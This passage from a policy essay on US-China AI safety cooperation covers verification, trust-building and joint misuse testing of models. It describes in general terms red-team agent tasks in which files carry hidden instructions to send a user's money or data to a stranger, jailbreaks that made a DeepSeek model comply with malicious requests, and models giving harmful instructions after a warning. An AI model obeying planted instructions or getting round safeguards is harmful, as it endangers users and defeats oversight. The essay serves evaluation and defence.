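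Relying on parallel action makes the talks easier to start but limits what they can achieve. Parallel action works for precautions that a country would take anyway, such as fixing a flaw in its own models. It doesn't work when a country would delay a dangerous model only if its rival did too. The case for starting with narrow projects therefore depends heavily on the claim that early work makes harder commitments possible later.

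### Shared knowledge of the danger

In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control is the wrong model for AI at present because the two sides see the risks differently and there is too little data. A joint project could reduce both problems. If engineers from the two countries ran the same test on the same model and watched it help a novice through the steps of a cyberattack, their governments would at least be arguing about the same result.

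Ernst Haas, a political scientist who studied European integration, thought that learning of this kind could change what governments want. *Transformations in World Politics* (Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues, 2005) contrasts this view with theories that treat a state's interests as fixed. Under those theories, a joint test can only help governments pursue goals they already have. If Haas was right, it might lead officials to see a danger to both countries in something they had considered an advantage for their own.

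But shared knowledge doesn't always encourage restraint. A joint test could show that a danger is smaller than feared, which would be useful to know but would weaken the case for a wider agreement. It could also persuade a defence ministry that a model would make a good weapon. Shared knowledge should make an agreement better informed, but it will make one more likely only if the evidence alarms both sides.

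### Checks that reveal enough but not too much

A more dependable benefit is a new way to check compliance. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals seldom agree to limit weapons even when both would save money. Fear of cheating is only part of the answer, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere. But those inspectors would also learn where the state is weak. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would do better to attack or build up its own forces.

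An example with invented figures shows how these limits can conflict. (It leaves out the model's discounting of future gains.) Suppose secret work on a forbidden weapon costs a state 1 and has a 10 per cent chance of success in a year, and success would be worth 40. Cheating is then worth 3 on average. An honest state receives benefits worth 10 from the agreement. A cheat loses them if the weapon works, because the model assumes that everyone then finds out, or if inspectors catch it first. If inspectors have a chance *p* of detecting work that hasn't yet succeeded, cheating doesn't pay when:

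(0.1 + 0.9*p*) × 10 ≥ 3

So *p*, the chance of detection, must be at least 22 per cent. If success would be worth 80, the average gain from cheating is 7 and *p* must be at least 67 per cent. If any inspection with more than a 50 per cent chance of detection would expose military secrets, an agreement is possible in the first case but not in the second.

Advanced AI probably resembles the harder case. A secret lead could be very valuable, and the same data centre can serve both hospitals and armed forces. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar power, because ships are large and look different from civilian goods. A training run is more like a cyber weapon in this respect, although its data centre is easier to find.

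A technical project can help by designing a check that reveals less. In the 1980s negotiations over intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then concluded that it couldn't accept them itself. American officials later devised a sensor that could recognise banned missiles leaving a factory without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones made there. The 1987 treaty included inspections that both sides could tolerate.

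An AI equivalent might confirm that a data centre had not carried out a forbidden training run, while revealing nothing about the models it was running. Each side would suspect a device that the other had built alone, so their engineers would have reason to design it together. This seems the strongest of the five ways a narrow project might help, because the device would work even if the project did not improve relations.

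Coe and Vaynman suggest other ways to ease the conflict. A neutral inspector whom both sides trusted could report only whether a state was complying. Better satellites and other sensors could let states check from a distance, and open societies are easier to observe without inspections. But better sensors can also be better spying tools. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes this point about small satellites and AI, and warns that better monitoring technology doesn't always make arms control easier. Engineers on a joint project would therefore have to improve their device while limiting what it could see.

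### Evidence of intentions

A rival may also learn something about a state's intentions from its decision to join a project. Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Kydd (2000) argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. He developed the idea further in a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*.

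A simple calculation in the spirit of Kydd's work shows why the choice of project matters. Suppose a government faces one of 100 possible rivals, 50 of which are trustworthy, so it starts with a 0.5 belief that its rival is trustworthy. A trustworthy rival joins a proposed project with probability 0.9, and the project is so easy that an untrustworthy rival joins with probability 0.8. On average, 45 trustworthy and 40 untrustworthy rivals would join. Seeing its rival join therefore raises the government's belief that the rival is trustworthy only from 0.5 to 45/85, or about 0.53.

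Now suppose the project is unattractive to a state with bad intentions, so that an untrustworthy rival joins with probability 0.2. Only 10 of the untrustworthy rivals join, and the belief that a rival that joins is trustworthy rises to 45 out of 55, or 0.82.

| Probability that an untrustworthy rival joins | Belief if the rival joins | Belief if the rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
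| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.11 |

A state reveals little about its intentions by joining a project that is easy to join, because a government with bad intentions also has good reason to take part. Joining raises others' belief that the state has good intentions by only 3 percentage points, while refusing lowers it by 17.

If each easy project gave independent evidence, thirteen of them would raise the belief as much as the single harder one. But a government that is pretending in the first project will probably keep pretending in the next twelve, so the number needed is likely to be much higher.

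Harder projects have a disadvantage too, because a trustworthy state may be afraid to join them. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain how Kydd's model deals with this. Two states meet twice, and each chooses whether to cooperate. A trustworthy state gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it exploits the other, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the other exploits it. An untrustworthy state gets 2 from exploiting the other and only 1 from mutual cooperation. The payoffs of the first meeting are proportional to its importance.

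The first meeting has to matter enough that an untrustworthy state won't cooperate just to exploit its rival at the second, but not so much that even a trustworthy state won't take the risk. With these payoffs, if each side sees a one-in-three chance that the other is trustworthy, the first meeting separates trustworthy states from untrustworthy ones when it is between two-thirds and two times as important as the second. If each sees only a one-in-ten chance, the range is from a fifth to a quarter. So deeply distrustful states can start smaller, but their first step can't be trivial, and they have less room for error in choosing it.

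Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all students, who played it for money. Players with trustworthy incentives made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to cooperate later when the first stakes were in the middle, as Kydd predicted.

Distrust was harder to overcome than Kydd had expected. When players started with a one-in-three chance of meeting a trustworthy partner, 60 to 80 per cent of trustworthy pairs still failed to cooperate at the end, even with moderate stakes. The experimenters had made conditions favourable to cooperation. Results from students playing for a dollar may not apply to governments, but governments also have to interpret much less clear evidence. *Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) shows that people tend to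 accept information that fits their broader beliefs and dismiss information that doesn't. An official who is sure of a rival's hostility may see even a gesture that requires real sacrifice as a trick.

This creates a problem for some proposals about AI. Xiao suggests that AI's effects on children, jobs and education may be the least politically sensitive subject, and therefore the easiest on which to show goodwill. But even a government that planned to break every promise about frontier models would want to protect its own children. A government would reveal much more about its intentions by handing over the records of an embarrassing accident, or by delaying a strong model until a joint test was complete.

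States can reach important agreements without being confident in each other. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that doubt can make them more likely. A government that is 90 per cent sure its rival would cheat has little reason to sign. As that figure falls towards 50 per cent, the possible gains start to justify a risk if monitoring is strong. In the calculation above, the harder project would raise a government's trust in its rival from 0.1 to 0.33. The government would still distrust its rival, but an agreement with good checks may be worth considering.

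### People who can work together

A joint project also gives officials practice in working together. Leon Lindberg, who built on Haas's ideas about Europe, noticed that European working groups brought thousands of national officials into frequent contact. Niemann and Schmitter's *Neofunctionalism* (2009) describes how this contact was expected to get officials used to looking for joint solutions and make them less likely to veto one another's proposals.

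A joint AI project could also connect technical experts with officials inside each country. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities have much of the knowledge about frontier models while governments have the authority to act in a crisis. An incident-reporting exercise would force each government to decide which engineers to call, who may release a technical log and who can speak to the other side. Those decisions would be useful in a real emergency even if the two countries never signed anything else.

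MacCarthy and Schonander hope that regular contact could grow into a wider network of specialists like the one linking AI safety institutes, which does not include China. This is plausible, but the comparison with Europe makes it look more promising than it is. European officials met constantly, and their governments had already committed to shared institutions. An American team that meets its Chinese counterpart a few times a year could lose most of its experienced members after one election.

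### Spillover

The most ambitious argument for starting small is spillover, in which cooperation on one task leads to cooperation on others. David Mitrany and Ernst Haas, who are both associated with the idea, had different views of how cooperation would grow. Mitrany thought an international organisation's form and purpose should follow from its task, and he didn't limit this principle to one region. Haas concentrated on Europe and gave much more weight to interest groups and to permanent institutions whose officials had their own ambitions.

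Haas's main example was the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s. Countries that shared a market in coal and steel needed compatible transport policies, because the materials had to move between them. Scholars later distinguished three forms of spillover. Functional spillover occurs when one task can't work properly without another, as with steel and transport. Political spillover occurs when businesses, unions or officials who benefit from cooperation ask for more. Cultivated spillover occurs when the staff of an international body promote new tasks.

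Haas at first believed that the process would be automatic, and in 1958 he predicted a European political community before the end of the Treaty of Rome's twelve-year transition. Instead, President Charles de Gaulle of France paralysed the Community in 1965–66, and by the mid-1970s Haas was calling the theory obsolete. It became popular again in the 1980s, when integration sped up. Niemann and Schmitter think critics have exaggerated how much the theory claimed to predict, but they agree that it cannot explain regional integration everywhere. The theory assumes that members have developed, varied economies and democratic governments.

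The United States and China don't fit those assumptions well, though limited functional spillover is possible. Institutes that have agreed on a test method may next want a secure computer on which both can run it and a common form for reporting surprising results, each of which would make the earlier work more useful.

However, nothing forces the two governments to continue. They can tolerate test scores that are hard to compare, whereas a steelmaker that can't get its steel to customers has a serious problem. Political and cultivated spillover look weaker still, because few companies would lose money if the cooperation ended, and the two countries have no common institution whose staff could push for more.

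### How much to attempt at first

Advocates of limited talks disagree about what the talks should produce. MacCarthy and Schonander want to begin with three dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could badly damage critical infrastructure. Specialists would exchange methods for testing models and reducing these risks. The two governments might discuss red lines, meaning uses or abilities they agree not to allow, but only after trust gradually returns.

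Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would aim for safety agreements that placed some constraints on Chinese development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, would have the two governments set up a way to manage crises and define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals exceed what the next round of talks can reasonably achieve.

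Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would start even smaller, with "selective sharing". According to China Daily, the two sides might first discuss incidents using information that is already public. This would be safe and quick, but by the trust calculation it would reveal almost nothing about intentions, since a government can repeat a news report whatever its intentions are. Its value would be in getting officials into the habit of talking. A project that also tested intentions, as McGuire's would, is harder to start, so governments may need to choose which benefit they want first.

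### Three objections

The most serious worry is that narrow work will replace harder commitments. A president can point to a joint test as proof of action on AI, and public pressure for limits on dangerous models may then fade. The few officials who understand the subject may also spend their time on test formats instead of those limits. Like Downs and colleagues' school orchestra, which makes few mistakes because it plays easy music, narrow projects could keep succeeding for years without leading to harder commitments.

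The risk that small projects will displace a stronger agreement depends on what governments would otherwise have done. In late 2026 the American president opposes any robust regulation, so there is no demanding agreement for a joint test to displace. A serious accident could change that, and a comfortable routine of small projects would then be an obstacle. Partners could reduce this risk by deciding on next steps in advance. For example, they could agree to hold talks on release rules within a month of any model passing a certain level on their shared test.

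Another objection is that one side will make its cooperation conditional on something more valuable, such as access to advanced chips. MacCarthy and Schonander want safety talks kept separate from export controls, and they reject any deal in which China limits its open models in return for better chips. McGuire agrees that the talks shouldn't cover export controls, although he wants those controls tightened.

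In practice the subjects are hard to separate. Xiao's seemingly small request for no new sanctions just before talks could rule out new restrictions for a third of the year, if the talks took place every three months and each side held off for a month beforehand. In the other direction, MacCarthy and Schonander warn that if American officials used safety talks to push China away from open models, China would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry. A small project offers some protection from such pressure, because neither government would give up much to save it.

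Critics also fear that a rival will use a project to gather information. Coe and Vaynman describe such a case in Iraq, where the CIA penetrated international weapons inspection teams in the 1990s and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and his security service. American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

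The same history shows why it is risky to infer a government's intentions from its refusal to join a project. The government may decline because it plans to cheat or because the project would expose its secrets, and its rival may be unable to tell which. Joint testing of AI models also carries security risks, so a project will reveal more about governments' intentions if its designers first remove the innocent reasons for declining.

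### The case for beginning broad

Some experts and the World Internet Conference's 2025 report favor starting with a wide framework, or at least not postponing one. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants US-China talks to focus on a few serious dangers, but insists that global AI governance must include developing countries and can't become a closed club. Sun would extend the nuclear pledge to other nuclear powers and bring it into the UN. Xiao, by contrast, said in May 2026 that a sweeping US-China framework was "unrealistic".

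One advantage of a broad negotiation is that governments can trade concessions on different subjects. Suppose a shared hacking test would leave the United States 4 points better off and China 1 point worse off, while a programme to train AI specialists in poorer countries would leave China 4 points better off and the United States 1 point worse off. China would refuse the first proposal on its own and the United States would refuse the second, but the two together would leave each country 3 points better off. Haas saw European negotiators make exchanges like this with the help of a mediating institution. MacCarthy and Schonander's rule against bargaining would prevent such exchanges.

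More subjects also mean more chances to disagree. A ten-part package has only a 35 per cent chance of acceptance if each part has a 90 per cent chance and a single refusal is enough to defeat the package. Negotiators can drop the disputed parts, but the resulting agreement may be as weak as the New Delhi Declaration.

People who expect dangerous systems soon have a different reason to skip the small steps. If each project takes a year and a real limit becomes possible only after the fourth, the limit may come too late. It makes more sense for them to negotiate something like MIRI's draft treaty immediately, even if it is unlikely to succeed. Someone who expects slower progress, or who thinks nobody yet knows how to verify such a limit, has more reason to start with the narrow technical projects.

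Fairness to other countries is harder to postpone. If American and Chinese specialists alone decide what a dangerous model is, their test could become the standard that a developer in Brazil or India has to meet. Cai similarly says that China would not accept risk assessments that the United States alone had defined. MacCarthy and Schonander would let wider initiatives proceed separately. That would keep the first project manageable, but other governments would have no say in the test unless the two countries published the method and let outsiders propose changes before anyone wrote it into law.

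## Shared testing of AI models for misuse

Testing models for misuse is a popular proposal for a first joint project between the United States and China. It could mean anything from agreeing on a definition to letting a rival's engineers question an unreleased model, so its risks depend on how closely the partners cooperate.

### Five steps

Shared testing can proceed in five steps, each of which usually reveals more than the one before.

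| Step | What passes between the partners | Who must hold it | What each side gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree on terms and risk thresholds | Definitions of harms, and the level at which a risk counts as severe | Officials and standards bodies; all of it can be public | It knows what the other's claims mean |
| 2. Exchange methods | Ways of choosing tasks, setting up models and marking answers | Testers in both countries; most of it can be public | Better tests of its own models |
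| 3. Run the same tests separately | Tasks, settings, scores and some transcripts | Both institutes, each on its own computers | A check on its own results |
| 4. Test a model together | Access to the model and to each other's testing systems | A small vetted team and the developer | Extra expertise, and evidence that both sides saw |
| 5. Accept each other's results | Conclusions, and enough about the testers' work to trust them | Regulators, and inspectors who can see confidential records | It doesn't have to repeat the other's tests |

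Thresholds are fairly safe to share, but they must describe something testers can observe. "A model that makes hacking easier" is too vague, because a search engine does that too. "A model that lets a beginner finish a job that takes a professional a day" is specific enough to test. A very exact threshold could hint at which attack a government fears most, so officials would probably leave out such detail.

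Testing methods become sensitive when they involve elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved performance on many tasks. Some developers now include this in their models' standing instructions. A tester who shares elicitation methods may therefore help a rival improve its own models.

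Two institutes that run the same tests separately have to share the test tasks. If a developer obtained the tasks and trained a model on them, the model's score would overstate its ability, so an institute that hands over private tasks may have to write new ones. Access to the model is easier if it is open-weight, because both institutes can download the same files.

Joint testing often requires access to something private, such as a closed model with its safeguards switched off. American companies would give up more than Chinese ones, because they keep most of their best models closed.

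Governments already accept one another's tests of some ordinary products, which saves manufacturers from repeating them in every country. To do the same for AI, a government would have to be sure that the foreign testers were competent and that nobody had deceived them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides audits of AI companies into four levels of assurance, from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where they can rule out serious deception. According to the paper, the best current practice reaches only the lowest level, the top two aren't yet feasible, and an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its system. A government would probably want one of the top two levels before relying on a rival's laboratory, so the United States and China are a long way from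 accepting each other's AI tests.

### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues consider four ways that cooperating with a rival on AI safety could go wrong. It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage. They rate four kinds of technical work against these risks.

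| Kind of work | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Opens the way to sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluation | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

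Protocols, meaning written procedures and best practices, get the lowest rating for every risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. For example, two countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on general standards for protecting model weights from theft, without describing any company's defences. The main danger is political, since states and companies often use standard-setting to their own advantage. World trade rules require governments to use international standards, and Chinese actors have used this requirement as a pretext for enforcing standards they had pushed through themselves. Bucknall and colleagues regard such behaviour as the exception, even for China.

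Verification research is also fairly safe, because it looks for ways to confirm claims, such as those about how much computing power a training run used. Partners can limit the work to facts that both already know. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly over each other's territory using only certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Some risk remains, because engineers may have to discuss their chip designs, and inspectors may learn about a data centre's security systems. A partner could also hide a flaw in a checking device and later use it to fake compliance. Publishing the design and paying people to find bugs in it would make this harder.

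Sharing infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A rival could use a shared computing centre meant for safety research to train a dangerous model, or could plant a backdoor in the system. Testing software is a safer kind of infrastructure to share. Two of the best-known packages, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, probably reveal nothing sensitive about national systems.

Evaluation has the problem of elicitation, or drawing out everything a model can do. A good test of a dangerous ability can also help a developer who wants to build that ability, by showing which version of a model is closer to having it. Tests of whether a model can help with weapons or hacking also require specialist knowledge that governments often keep secret. Joint testing could give a rival access to a model, though Bucknall and colleagues think the rival is unlikely to be able to do harm entirely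 unnoticed.

Bucknall and colleagues therefore judge verification research and protocols to be easier for rivals to cooperate on than evaluation. Partners working on protocols or verification can mostly use facts both already know, while an evaluation produces new knowledge, some of it dangerous. This is a serious problem for making misuse testing the first joint project, because the most alarming kinds of misuse also have the most sensitive tests.

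The gap between the ratings is small, though. Evaluation is rated half a step riskier than verification research on three of the risks and the same on sabotage, and no rating is higher than moderate. Bucknall and colleagues don't compare the benefits of each kind of work, and they say the ratings are no reason to avoid evaluation. Their evaluation category also includes harmless tests, such as checking whether a model gives false or biased answers. The first two steps of shared testing, agreeing on terms and exchanging methods, are mostly work on protocols, which they consider the safest kind of work.

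Verification research also has a disadvantage as a first project because it is useful only when there is a promise to check, and the United States and China have made none about how their companies build frontier models. Better test methods are useful immediately. However, these ratings date from April 2025, when models were much worse at hacking, so methods for hacking tests are probably more sensitive now than they were rated then.

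### Two proposals for exchanging methods

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls technical discussions about testing "delicate but doable". Sheehan wants the two countries to share approaches to testing for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering novel pathogens or deliberately evading human control. Like Bucknall and colleagues, Sheehan accepts that learning to test for an ability can be close to learning to build it, so Sheehan would share only techniques that add much more safety than capability. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, Americans would probably want even an adversary to adopt it.

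Small gains in capability would add up over many exchanges. If each technique removed a quarter of the remaining risk and made the model 2 per cent more capable, ten of them would remove about 94 per cent of the risk and make the model about 22 per cent more capable. That still looks like a good trade, but officials would have to decide without reliable figures for either effect, and a defence ministry might care mainly about the gain in capability.

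If detailed exchanges turned out to be too risky, Sheehan would have the two sides discuss their broader approaches to testing. American officials can't simply trust a Chinese counterpart who claims to take a risk seriously, but a long conversation often shows whether the other side has thought about the problem. The United States could also learn from China, which already requires developers to register and test some models. Sheehan rules out loosening chip controls in exchange for safety work and would leave the talks if that were all China wanted.

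The World Internet Conference's 2026 report is more ambitious. It proposes starting with exchanges of methods and joint evaluations, and only gradually exploring mutual recognition of results. The early work would cover common risk categories and test conditions, jointly built benchmarks, and joint red-teaming "under controlled conditions". Its first subjects include hacking, fraud and biosecurity. This groups the second and fourth steps together, although joint red-teaming would reveal far more than a discussion of methods. The proposal therefore depends heavily on what the controlled conditions are, which the report leaves to the partners to decide.

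One of its suggestions is that testers report what a model can do separately from the risk that remains once its safeguards are on. This would help even if the two countries never tested anything together. If both reported results this way, readers could compare them despite the mismatch that Siddiqui and colleagues found between Chinese tests for forbidden content and American tests for help with weapons.

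Both proposals begin with methods, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has promised that the US and China will exchange testing practices. Mutual recognition would be hard even without rivalry. In the World Internet Conference's sample of 24 countries, fewer than 40 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for red-teaming and testing whole systems, and fewer than 30 per cent had such arrangements for mutual recognition of certificates and related cross-border enforcement.

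### British and American tests before release

Britain and the United States have gone furthest. In late 2024 their AI safety institutes jointly published tests of two American models, an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The companies gave both institutes access before release. Each institute ran its own tests, on subjects including hacking, biology and software development. The American institute found that o1 solved 45 per cent of a set of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best model it used for comparison solved 35 per cent.

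These projects gave both governments access to the models, but their tests were largely separate. The projects had advantages that a Chinese-American project would lack: Britain and the United States have shared intelligence for decades, and the developers agreed to take part.

### The network of institutes

A wider arrangement includes ten governments and institutions, but not China. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

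The group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a new focus on the science of testing and names Britain as the network's coordinator.

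No Chinese institute has a recorded role in the network's work either, even in its tests of Chinese languages. Australia ran some of the Mandarin tests, and Canada handled Cantonese. The models the network has named came from American and French companies. China has bodies that could take part, such as the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, whose Zeng Yi co-led the World Internet Conference's report.

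The network has published three joint exercises. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, recorded what each member did in them and had found no later exercise by October 2026.

| Exercise | Leaders | Other named participants | Models | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, UK, Singapore | None | Llama 3.1 405B | Three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages |
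| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, United States | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking |
| July 2025 | Singapore, UK | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea | Two unnamed agents in each part | Fraud and leaks of private information in nine languages; hacking |

The United States helped lead the first exercise, but its only contribution to the second was to comment on the hacking results, and it took no part in the third. A shared project can therefore lose a leading AI state in less than a year, even when its members are allies.

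### What the first two exercises found

In the first exercise, a pilot, the American institute tested Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, on the same knowledge questions in 14 languages. The model did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba.

The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covers languages including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. Singapore put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two models. Another AI model judged the answers, and native speakers checked its judgments.

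Adan and colleagues report that the AI judge and the human checkers disagreed on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, including 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 18.9 per cent in Japanese. In Kiswahili, the two tested models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points. The models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. A judge that looks only for a refusal can easily miss this.

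### What happened when the institutes tested agents

The third exercise was the most ambitious. Its stated purpose was to improve testing methods, so the scores were secondary. In the part on fraud and leaks, the participants adapted public benchmarks and Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, for a total of 156 tasks in each language. In some tasks, the user directly asked the agent to do something harmful. In others, the user made a harmless request, such as to read a file, but the file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger.

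Seah, Zheng and colleagues report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) that the larger agent passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23 per cent. In the previous exercise, which tested conversation, even the worst category had a higher pass rate than the best category in this one. The models and tasks were different, so this is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe. Not every failure was dangerous, since an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or using its tools badly. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks failed in execution.

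In the hacking part, Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran two open models on two public sets of capture-the-flag challenges. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms the EU's role. The institutes started from the same settings, then varied them one at a time to see which ones affected the score.

The choice of challenges affected the results most. Changing the written instructions or removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference. One model did worse when testers raised its "temperature", a setting that makes its output more random, while the other was hardly affected. Two institutes that used different temperatures could therefore disagree about which model was better at hacking.

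Doubling one model's text allowance hardly improved its results on the harder set of challenges, even though it had run out of text in 81 per cent of its failed attempts. This suggests that the model was using its allowance badly rather than needing a larger one. Repeating the tests was more useful. On the easier set, a model solved about half of the challenges in some attempts but not in others. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

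### Why the scores were hard to compare

The biggest problem was marking the results. In the third exercise, AI judges disagreed with people on between 15 and 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, usually because the AI judges were too lenient. One task told an agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the AI judges classified it as harmless.

Errors like these can be larger than the difference between models. If people pass an agent on 46 per cent of tasks and an AI judge wrongly passes it on another 20 per cent, an institute using human markers will report 46 per cent and one using the AI judge will report 66 per cent for the same behaviour. Mandarin would be a particular problem for a US-China test, because both AI judges were stricter than people in that language. With automatic marking, a model could look safer in English than in Mandarin when it was equally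 safe in both.

People also disagreed with each other. Seah and colleagues mention two borderline questions: whether unblocking a website is always unsafe, and whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The nine participants had trouble with such cases even though none were rivals. American and Chinese testers would probably disagree more about unblocking websites, since the Chinese government blocks many foreign ones.

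Translation also caused errors. A translator might change a name in the task but not in the program the agent had to use, so the agent would look for something that didn't exist. The exercise was also small, with only 156 tasks, so a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks. If two institutes had each drawn a different set of 156 tasks from one large pool, chance alone could easily have put their scores for the larger agent as much as 11 points apart.

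The network has since published its first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which draws on some of these lessons. It recommends always using the same scoring rules when comparing models, but not always the same prompts. A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another, so testers who want to measure a model's full ability may have to adapt the prompt. They should record every change so that others can judge whether the test was fair.

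The guide came out in July 2026, 20 months after the network began. It covers only existing tests that computers can mark. It leaves out the tests that matter most for misuse, which are tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person do harm. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about nineteenfold in 20 months. A US-China project that took as long would set standards for models no longer in use.

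### Who runs the tests

Countries can take part in an exercise without having much control over it. Adan and colleagues found that the leading institutes ran the main tests in all three exercises and built the tools for analysing them. Kenya wrote its own fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the marking rules. Canada translated, marked and analysed answers, but has no recorded role in running a model. The published records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

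An arrangement like Kenya's would not work between rivals. If American testers ran every model and sent the answers to Beijing for marking, Chinese testers could not check whether the answers were genuine. Each side needs to be able to run the whole test itself, including the parts the other side wrote.

### American tests of Chinese models

The United States also tests Chinese models without China's cooperation. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI, the American institute, to examine them for censorship and Communist Party talking points. That September, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. When CAISI used a common technique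 to get round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI was far ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI's later test of DeepSeek V4 Pro also estimated how many months the model was behind the American frontier, which measures competition more than safety. For American models, by contrast, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework in August for testing how well they can hack.

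A test result can be accurate even if an official uses it to promote American products. Chinese developers could use CAISI's findings to make their agents safer, and customers anywhere would want to know about the weaknesses. But Chinese officials have good reason to expect that any bad score from a shared test would appear in an American press release. They also would not agree to measure how often a model repeats the Party's views, as CAISI did. The partners would therefore have to agree on what to measure and what to publish before running any tests.

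Many Chinese models are open-weight, so CAISI can test them at any time. Cooperating with China would therefore give the American government little extra access to those models. It would gain more from learning how Chinese companies test their models before publishing the weights, while they can still decide not to release them.

### What a first US-China test could contain

A good first subject would be how well AI agents refuse to help with fraud. Both countries prosecute fraud, and they have already agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency (Bucknall et al.). Public test tasks exist, and the network has already found many of the practical problems. Testers wouldn't need secret knowledge of weapons or unpatched software flaws. They could use one open-weight model from each country, so no company would have to open its systems to a rival.

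Each side might write 100 tasks involving imaginary banks and email accounts, in both English and Mandarin. The other side would check the translations, and the two would replace any task whose harmfulness they disputed. Both institutes would then run all 200 tasks five times in each language on each of the two models, using the same settings. Each institute would do its 4,000 runs on its own computers. People from both countries would mark the same sample of answers without seeing one another's marks.

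The partners would exchange the tasks, settings, transcripts and scores. They would keep their private tests, closed models and best elicitation techniques to themselves. Because both would run the same tasks on the same models, a ten-point gap in their results would probably come from the set-up or the marking, and they could look for the cause. In their report, they would explain how far the results agreed and why they differed. They would not rank the models, so the report would be less useful for advertising. They could also publish the method so that other countries could propose changes.

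This test would provide little information about the most dangerous kinds of misuse, and even a government with bad intentions could easily join it. It would be useful for checking whether the two institutes can get the same result when they follow the same procedure. If they can't do that for fraud, there is no point in comparing their claims about hacking.

Joint tests could cover hacking next, using public challenges. For its third exercise, the network used a set of these challenges in a version that CAISI had prepared and posted on GitHub. Chinese testers could use the same software without learning anything that the United States hasn't already made public.

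Tests of whether models can help with biological weapons should stay separate for much longer. According to AISI's summary, Canada's institute argues that testers should be open about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous questions and ways of breaking safeguards. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure computing environments that keep test data private, which could eventually let one side run its tests on the other's closed model. With an open-weight model, each side could more simply run its own secret questions and tell the other only whether the model had crossed an agreed threshold. If both reported that it had, they would have independent evidence of the same danger without revealing their questions to each other.

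## Whether narrow projects have led to wider agreements before

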